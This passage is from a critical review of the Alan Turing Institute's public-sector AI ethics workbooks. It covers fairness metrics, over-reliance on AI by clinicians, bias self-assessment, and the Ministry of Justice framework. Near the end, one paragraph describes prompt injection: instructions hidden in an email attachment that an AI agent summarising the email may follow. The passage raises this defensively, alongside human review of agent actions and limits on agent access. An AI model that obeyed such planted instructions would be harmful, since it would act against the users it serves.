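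This leaves a team with little help if its members disagree. A good start is to ask which error would do the most harm, and to whom. The Open University did something similar in another DSIT-funded project, on a system that alerts tutors to struggling students. Its researchers considered the types and severity of the system's errors, along with existing gaps in results between groups of students. They chose demographic parity and equal opportunity (another name for true positive rate parity), and found that levels of gender and disability bias varied across modules. A team can measure two conflicting metrics as long as it doesn't promise to satisfy both.

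The workbook's advice is less careful on how to correct a model once the team has chosen a metric. The main text requires the team to apply every rule uniformly to everyone, but an appendix lists techniques that use a different threshold or even a different model for each group. Leslie and colleagues do not explain how to reconcile the two. The appendix also describes reweighting, which changes how much particular training examples count, as advantageous in highly regulated sectors because it is simple to calculate and oversee. But DSIT warns that people may interpret reweighting in favour of disadvantaged groups as positive discrimination. The workbook tells teams to check that their chosen metric is lawful, and they should check the correction method as well.

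### Fairness in use and in the wider system

System implementation fairness depends on the staff who use the model, and they can rely on it too much. In one case, pathologists accept a system's high-confidence prediction that a slide contains no tumour, despite some evidence of one. The project team later discovers that the system was treating fat tissue as a sign of health. In another case, GPs correctly judge from memory and concentration tests that a patient does not have Alzheimer's disease, but change their minds because a speech model predicts that the patient does. Its developers had trained it mainly on native English speakers from one region, and it wrongly flags people who speak differently.

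Staff can also trust a system too little. In an example from the workbook, some doctors reject a model's warnings of very early breast cancer because they can't see the cancer themselves.

The main remedy that Leslie and colleagues offer is training. Staff should learn that the model's outputs are statistical generalisations, study the mistakes people tend to make with them, and consider each person's circumstances. The interface should also make the system's reasons clear. This is sound advice, but a doctor can't learn from general training whether to be more sceptical or less. The pathologists needed to doubt their system, while the breast cancer doctors needed to trust theirs, and the two situations look much the same to the people in them. Staff therefore also need to know where their particular model tends to fail. In the case study, the pathology team responds by retraining the clinicians,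 with no mention of repairing the model, which the team should also do.

It can be hard to establish that someone has relied on a system too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, uses the example of hiring. A person overseeing a hiring system has to apply discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and not just the developer's statistical measure of fairness. If people dispute which result is fair, they can also dispute whether the overseer should have overruled the system. A public body that wants to monitor over-reliance would do better to start with decisions where it can later establish the right answer, such as diagnoses.

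The last kind, ecosystem fairness, concerns the institutions and markets around a project. For instance, if commercial suppliers control most of the funding, they may build systems with little regard for their wider effects on fairness. Leslie and colleagues call for transforming unjust economic, legal and political structures, which is well beyond a project team's power. But a team can demand evidence about bias from its suppliers and recruit people with different backgrounds.

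### The bias self-assessment and the fairness position statement

Two documents are supposed to turn all this into routine work. The team begins the bias self-assessment during planning, using the PS Report, and returns to it at each relevant stage and after each SIA. It has three steps:

1. Study the biases that can arise at each stage of a project.
2. Identify those that could affect this project.
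3. Decide what to do about each one, and write it down.

For the first step, the workbook lists nearly 40 biases, sorted by whether they come from society, the data, the design of the system, the wider ecosystem or people's own thinking. Although the workbook is about healthcare, it leaves out several medical biases that appear in the Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Self-assessment and Risk Management*, a companion web page. One is diagnostic access bias, where some groups are missing from the data because they couldn't get tested. Another is the feedback loop in which doctors follow a model's mistaken advice and the model is later trained on their decisions. The web page's longer list would serve health teams better.

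The fairness position statement covers only the choice of metric. The team publishes a plain-language explanation of which metrics it used and why, so that affected people can review it. This makes it harder for a team to choose whichever metric makes its model look best. The statement would be even more useful if the team also published the measured results for each group.

Participants practise writing a statement for a system that helps GPs diagnose 20 common skin conditions and flags high-risk cases for referral. The developers used 30,000 cases diagnosed by 25 dermatologists, and tested whether the system performed equally well across ethnic groups. In a pilot, however, clinicians report that it frequently misdiagnoses patients with dark skin. The tests by ethnic group had missed the problem because, among Black patients, the system's sensitivity is lower for those with darker skin.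 The developers plan to add data from people with dark skin and to base their fairness metrics on skin type.

A good self-assessment could have caught this earlier. The workbook lists representation bias, where the data contain too few people from a group, and cohort bias, where a team defaults to traditional or easily measured categories. It also lists population bias, where the people in the training data differ from those the system will serve. The developers' changes may not fix population bias, because dermatologists diagnosed the training cases and the pilot took place in hospitals, but the system is for GPs, whose patients mostly have milder conditions.

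True positive rate parity across skin types is a strong candidate for the metric, because a missed cancer is the worst error. The position statement could explain that the team compares the share of high-risk cases the system catches for each skin type, and why. A team could satisfy this metric by making the system worse for patients with lighter skin, so it should also set a minimum true positive rate for every skin type. It needs to watch false positives too, since unnecessary referrals take up the time of dermatologists, who are already in short supply.

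### Recent evidence on metrics, explanations and checklists

McConvey and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against relying on metrics. They studied a model that predicts which students at a public college in Ontario will complete their programmes, so that advisers can help the others. Colleges often buy such systems and can't change the underlying model, so the researchers used 168,550 student records to try six methods that work without access to it, mostly by adjusting its predictions.

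The methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two widened the gap between international and domestic students because the researchers' versions treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already favoured them. Under one of these methods, the share of struggling international students who the model wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56% to 77%, and those students would not have been offered help. Another method nearly equalised the selection rates, but it flagged about half of all students, while advisers could realistically reach only 8% to 25%.

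McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the metrics on a dashboard converge while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. They examined one college and simulated the restrictions of a purchased system, so the exact results may not hold elsewhere. Still, the study weakens the case for the workbook's appendix of technical fixes, especially those that adjust a finished model. The appendix includes one of the six methods, fitting a separate model for each group, which changed almost nothing. The study supports the workbook's broader advice to settle fairness questions before building or buying, and to make suppliers show what they have done.

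The evidence on telling staff how a system is biased is more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without expertise to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a visual explanation of the system's ethnic bias, in varying orders. Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the explanations than when they decided alone. But the explanations improved fairness only marginally compared with the recommendations by themselves, so much of the benefit may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced.

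The researchers also simulated the bias in the explanations and equalised reoffending rates between groups in the data, which removes the main cause of conflict between metrics. The result modestly supports the workbook's advice on interfaces, but it does not show that trained officials would do the same with a system that really was biased.

The evidence for training is weaker. The Open University held focus groups with the tutors who receive its alerts, and DSIT reports that training and professional judgement were an important safeguard against uncritical reliance. This fits the workbook's advice, but focus groups are a poor way to detect over-reliance because people who rely too much on a system may not notice.

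DSIT gives better support for choosing metrics to suit each use. In its recruitment project, researchers asked language models to rank nearly identical CVs with different names. One model tended to favour women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job. An employer that averaged the results across both jobs could have concluded that the model had little gender bias.

DSIT also concludes that all four projects found some bias, but that is a generous reading of one project's results. A team from the Turing tested a model that classifies the tone of financial news and found no significant disparity between the Global North and Global South. It did find that the model performed inconsistently on real news, and that a strongly positive statement or a large number could change the model's predictions.

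None of these studies tests a bias checklist, so they aren't direct evidence that the self-assessment improves decisions. But they do suggest that a team should test for biases as well as discuss them. The researchers at King's College London ran their model on patient data and found that it had trouble with short records, which a team that only discussed a list of biases could easily have missed. A team can use the list to decide what to test for, so the third step of the self-assessment should include a test for every bias the team can measure.

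## How public bodies have tested, used and judged the workbooks

Public bodies helped test the three workbooks, promoted them to their staff, and produced or commissioned guides that closely resemble them. But nobody appears to have measured whether teams that use the workbooks build fairer or safer AI systems than teams that don't.

### Pilots before publication

According to the Alan Turing Institute's acknowledgements, the Ministry of Justice helped test the activities in both sustainability workbooks and review their content. The ICO did the same for the fairness workbook and wrote its section on data protection law, under which organisations should use personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect. The EHRC contributed the section on the equality duty. Leslie and colleagues thank the EHRC only for its content, but Leslie later said it had also helped with the pilots.

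The two regulators oversee the laws they describe, so their sections carry some authority. The pilots are weaker evidence because the named testers were a justice ministry and two regulators, while the sustainability case study is about a council's planning team and the fairness one is about healthcare. A planning officer might have noticed that the housing model would learn to reject the overlooked sites it was supposed to find.

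The Ministry of Justice had also helped to shape the ideas behind the exercises it was testing. It had worked with the Turing on data ethics since 2018, according to its *Principles to Practice* (2025), and interviews with its staff helped to produce the SUM Values.

Smera Jayadeva, one of the authors, said at the launch that feedback from pilot participants was central to the programme's design. But neither the acknowledgements nor the launch report includes the number of participants, their criticisms, or what the authors changed in response. Trying the exercises on civil servants was worth doing, but the pilots don't show what anyone learned.

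### The launch and later promotion

The institute launched the series on 2 November 2023, during the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The speakers praised it, according to *AI at a Turning Point*, Queen Mary University of London's report on the event. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, welcomed the workbooks as more detailed and practical than the 2019 guidance. Rebeka Wilson of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, liked the non-technical language and visuals, and thought they would help senior leaders discuss AI.

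Most of the other speakers were connected to the workbooks. Cami Rincón co-wrote them, Helen Margetts co-directed the Turing programme that produced them, and Claire Lesko of the EHRC had supplied content. Wilson's praise counts for more, but it was about what the workbooks could do for councils, which had barely had time to try them.

On the panel, Lesko said that some local authorities had not initially realised that AI was in use within their remit. This is a serious problem for the workbooks, because their method begins with a project team describing its plans. If a supplier quietly adds AI to software that a council already uses, there may be no such team. Wilson described uneven readiness, gaps in skills and a risk-averse culture. Rincón added that stakeholder engagement often falls short, and that public bodies have limited resources for it.

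Robert Bancroft, also of the EHRC, gave the most specific warning. He said public bodies mostly considered equality as part of their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), so any change to the DPIA rules would also affect equality. The basic duty to carry out a DPIA has survived so far. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, lists the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 among the laws that teams must follow, and still requires a DPIA for high-risk processing. The government also tells teams to complete a separate equality impact assessment. Teams that do so won't depend on the DPIA to catch discrimination, but Bancroft's warning still applies to bodies that treat the two assessments as one.

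Lesko also hoped for a repository of the AI systems that public bodies use. Central government departments, and arm's-length bodies that deal directly with the public, must now publish records of their algorithmic tools. But the UK Government only recommends this for councils, where Lesko had seen the confusion.

Promotion continued after the launch. In 2024, contributors to Knowledge Hub, an online network for public sector staff, listed the Alan Turing Institute's introductory and sustainability workbooks, and later the whole series. That September, Leslie prepared slides on the programme for the Asian Development Bank. The Data and AI Ethics Community's *An Alan Turing Institute workshop on AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* advertised a one-hour online session for public sector workers in February 2025, with an overview of the PBG Framework and one short group activity. That was enough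 time for an introduction but not for a workbook, since Part One alone has five activities. These events and listings gave officials chances to hear about the series, but they don't show how many went on to use it.

### The guide for the Department for Business and Trade

The Turing's guide for the Department for Business and Trade is dated October 2023, a month before the launch, but appeared online in February 2024. The department wanted clearer rules for AI after advice from the Government Internal Audit Agency and recent progress in large language models, the systems behind most modern chatbots. In the foreword, Jason Kitcat, the department's director of digital, data and technology, calls the approach "thoughtful, rigorous and rooted in public service values".

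Most of the guide's structure comes from the wider PBG Framework, including the six SSAFE-D Principles, the log and the PS Report. The Alan Turing Institute sets out that framework in the introductory workbook, which Wong did not co-write. The guide also covers stakeholder engagement and impact assessment, as the sustainability workbooks do. Its appendix on bias self-assessment, a central tool of the fairness workbook, is more than 35 pages long.

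This overlap doesn't mean the department adopted the three workbooks. In the guide, the Alan Turing Institute calls the series a complement to it and doesn't name any one workbook as its source. The same group of researchers worked on both at about the same time, and Michael Katell, who supervised the guide, co-wrote all three workbooks. The guide's acknowledgements list Katell, five other researchers and the illustrator, but not Wong, so there is no basis for crediting Wong with the guide.

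The guide also covers procurement, intellectual property and an organisation's readiness for AI. These additions suggest that the department wanted something its staff could use in daily work. The foreword was written before staff had the chance to use the guide, so it isn't evidence of whether they do.

### The Ministry of Justice's framework

The Ministry of Justice (2025) developed its AI and Data Science Ethics Framework with the Turing and published it in June 2025. The framework is the clearest example of a public body using these ideas, but it's hard to tell how much of it comes from the workbooks.

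The Ministry of Justice's *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework* (2025) lists five SAFE-D principles, while the workbooks have six. The ministry covers safe and reliable outputs under sustainability instead of making safety a separate principle. Teams work through a booklet of exercises and questionnaires for each of the design, development and deployment phases. They must still carry out data protection impact assessments and the ministry's other usual checks.

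The Ministry of Justice's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025) is the closest match to Wong's workbooks. It takes teams through the same three steps as Part One and offers the same four levels of involvement, with the same ratings for stakeholders' control.

The ministry improves on the workbooks in one way by telling staff that they do not have to reveal personal information during the positionality exercise if they feel uncomfortable. This matters in a workplace, where someone's manager may be in the room.

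Another, more worrying difference is that the ministry describes a main goal of engagement as building trust and gaining "social license", meaning that stakeholders, especially those at risk of harm, accept the project. A team that sets out to win acceptance could easily slip into the cosmetic engagement the Turing warns about in the workbooks, because it has already decided what answer it wants. Prisoners or their families might have good reasons to reject a system, and the team needs to be ready to hear them.

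The similarities could have come from Part One or from earlier work that both documents share. The Ministry of Justice says that its collaboration with the Turing helped to produce both the framework and the workbooks, which suggests that the two were developed alongside each other rather than one from the other. The ministry credits the Turing for the materials but names no individual authors. Wong lists the framework among past projects, separately from the workbooks, so Wong probably worked on it. The listing doesn't describe Wong's role, so it isn't evidence that Wong wrote any particular part of the framework.

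Frontline staff and a network of "Data Ethics Champions" helped to design the documents the ministry published, and project teams have begun to test them. Computer Weekly's *Ministry of Justice unveils strategy for safe, secure AI* describes the framework as part of a three-year plan that also includes a new chief AI officer. The ministry calls the current tools "version one" and wants to adapt them for other work, such as procurement.

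### Evidence that the method works

The best available evidence of an effect comes from one of those tests, on the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which predicts how many violent incidents are likely to involve each person in custody over the next year. Prisons use it alongside other information to manage safety. Will Miller, the lead data scientist for prison safety, says the ministry's framework gave the team a structured way to review ethical issues, reassure its partners and plan how to monitor the tool.

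This benefit is believable, but there is little evidence for it. Miller's team was responsible for the review, and the quotation comes from a blog post launching the framework. Miller doesn't mention any flaws the team found or changes it made to the tool. An outside evaluator would want to know whether the estimates are equally accurate across ethnic groups, and whether staff are more likely to record incidents involving some groups than others. If staff are, the tool could be unfair even if its estimates appeared equally accurate, as in the Obermeyer case. This is also evidence about the ministry's framework, and only indirectly about the workbooks.

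There is no known independent evaluation of the workbooks, nor any known detailed criticism or scholarly discussion of their content. Public bodies therefore have to judge them mainly on their content, though the lack of evaluation isn't evidence that they fail. The UK Government advises teams to consider commissioning external evaluations of their AI projects, and the Turing could commission one of its training. A cheap trial would be to give several teams the same description of a system with known flaws, have half of them use the fairness workbook, and compare how many flaws each group finds. Following real projects to see whether teams change their systems because of the workbooks would be better still.

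It is also unclear how many teams use the workbooks. According to UKAuthority, Leslie said in 2023 that the earlier guidance was widely used, but he was referring to the 2019 document. *GDS's user research on AI in government* (2025), from the Government Digital Service, found that teams running live AI services relied on existing frameworks and processes for data products, and needed regular updates on new guidance. Teams have to find time for a separate course alongside those processes, so the Ministry of Justice's approach of building the exercises into its own project stages seems more likely to last.

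### General-purpose models and current guidance

The workbooks were developed between 2021 and 2023, and most of their case studies involve a model that makes one kind of prediction, such as whether a site is suitable for housing. Public bodies now also use general-purpose models that can write text, answer questions and operate other software. On the Ministry of Justice's *AI and Data Science Ethics Framework* blog page, for example, staff describe using GitHub Copilot to write code and AI to transcribe foreign-language recordings.

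The workbooks do discuss some risks of large AI models. The fairness workbook includes an offensive chatbot built on a large language model, and in Part One the institute warns that people could misuse a powerful "frontier" model to create cybersecurity threats, bioweapons or disinformation. But neither passage explains how to test such a model.

Parts of the method still fit well. In Part Two, the Alan Turing Institute starts the SIA by asking whether AI is the right solution, which is as useful to ask about a chatbot as about a housing model. Tasks that assume the team trained the model itself are harder to apply.

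| Task in the workbooks | Model that the team trains | General-purpose model that the team buys |
|---|---|---|
| Question the target variable | The team chooses what the model predicts | There is no single target, so the team has to examine each use |
| Complete a Data Factsheet | The team records where the data came from | The team depends on what the supplier discloses |
| Compare errors across groups | The team can often check predictions against known outcomes | The team first has to decide what counts as a bad answer |
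| Repeat the SIA | The team knows when it has changed the model | The supplier may change the model, so the team needs to track updates |

The fairness workbook does contain one metric that transfers easily to chatbots, which checks whether a person's result would change if they belonged to a different group. A team could send a chatbot the same question under many different names and compare the replies, much as DSIT's researchers did with CVs. The fictional team in the workbook's example finds the problem after the service goes live, but this test could reveal it beforehand.

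Newer government guidance covers more of these problems. The UK Government's ethics framework distinguishes unfair access to services from harmful portrayals of people, such as stereotypes. The workbook's formulas don't measure these portrayals. The framework also recommends asking suppliers how often a language model produces made-up information, and warns that common techniques for explaining a model's outputs may not work on language models.

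Agents, which use a model to plan a task and carry it out through other software, need further checks. The UK Government's AI Playbook, a guide to using AI in the public sector, explains that an attacker can hide instructions in an email attachment, and that a model summarising the email may follow them. The government therefore wants a person to review each action before the model takes it. This is sensible for an agent that sends a few emails, but it is much harder to do properly for one that takes hundreds of steps, because a reviewer who has approved many harmless actions may stop looking closely. The workbook's advice on over-reliance applies here, but its examples are about clinicians checking one prediction at a time. Teams also need to limit which systems an agent can reach and what it can do without approval.

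The government cites the series in its current guidance, but not the workbooks that credit Wong. In the ethics framework, it recommends the safety workbook, the 2019 guidance and a Turing overview of stakeholder engagement. It also recommends "positionality-aware analysis" and "meaningful and inclusive deliberation", phrases that strongly resemble those in the sustainability workbooks. This suggests some influence, although the ideas could have reached the government through other Turing work. The government uses "sustainability" mainly in its environmental sense, so officials who use both sources will need to distinguish this from the workbooks' meaning. It also suggests ways to measure energy, water and carbon, which are missing from the workbooks.

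The Alan Turing Institute's website for the series was still online in August 2026. On it, the institute calls the workbooks "living documents", invites feedback and names a current team, but dates the updating of the guidance to 2021–2023 and mentions no later revision. The AI Playbook came out in February 2025, when the Government Digital Service promised in *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) to update it regularly. For a project that uses language models or agents, the newer guidance is the better source of technical and security checks, and the workbooks are mainly useful for working out whom the system could harm and how to involve them.
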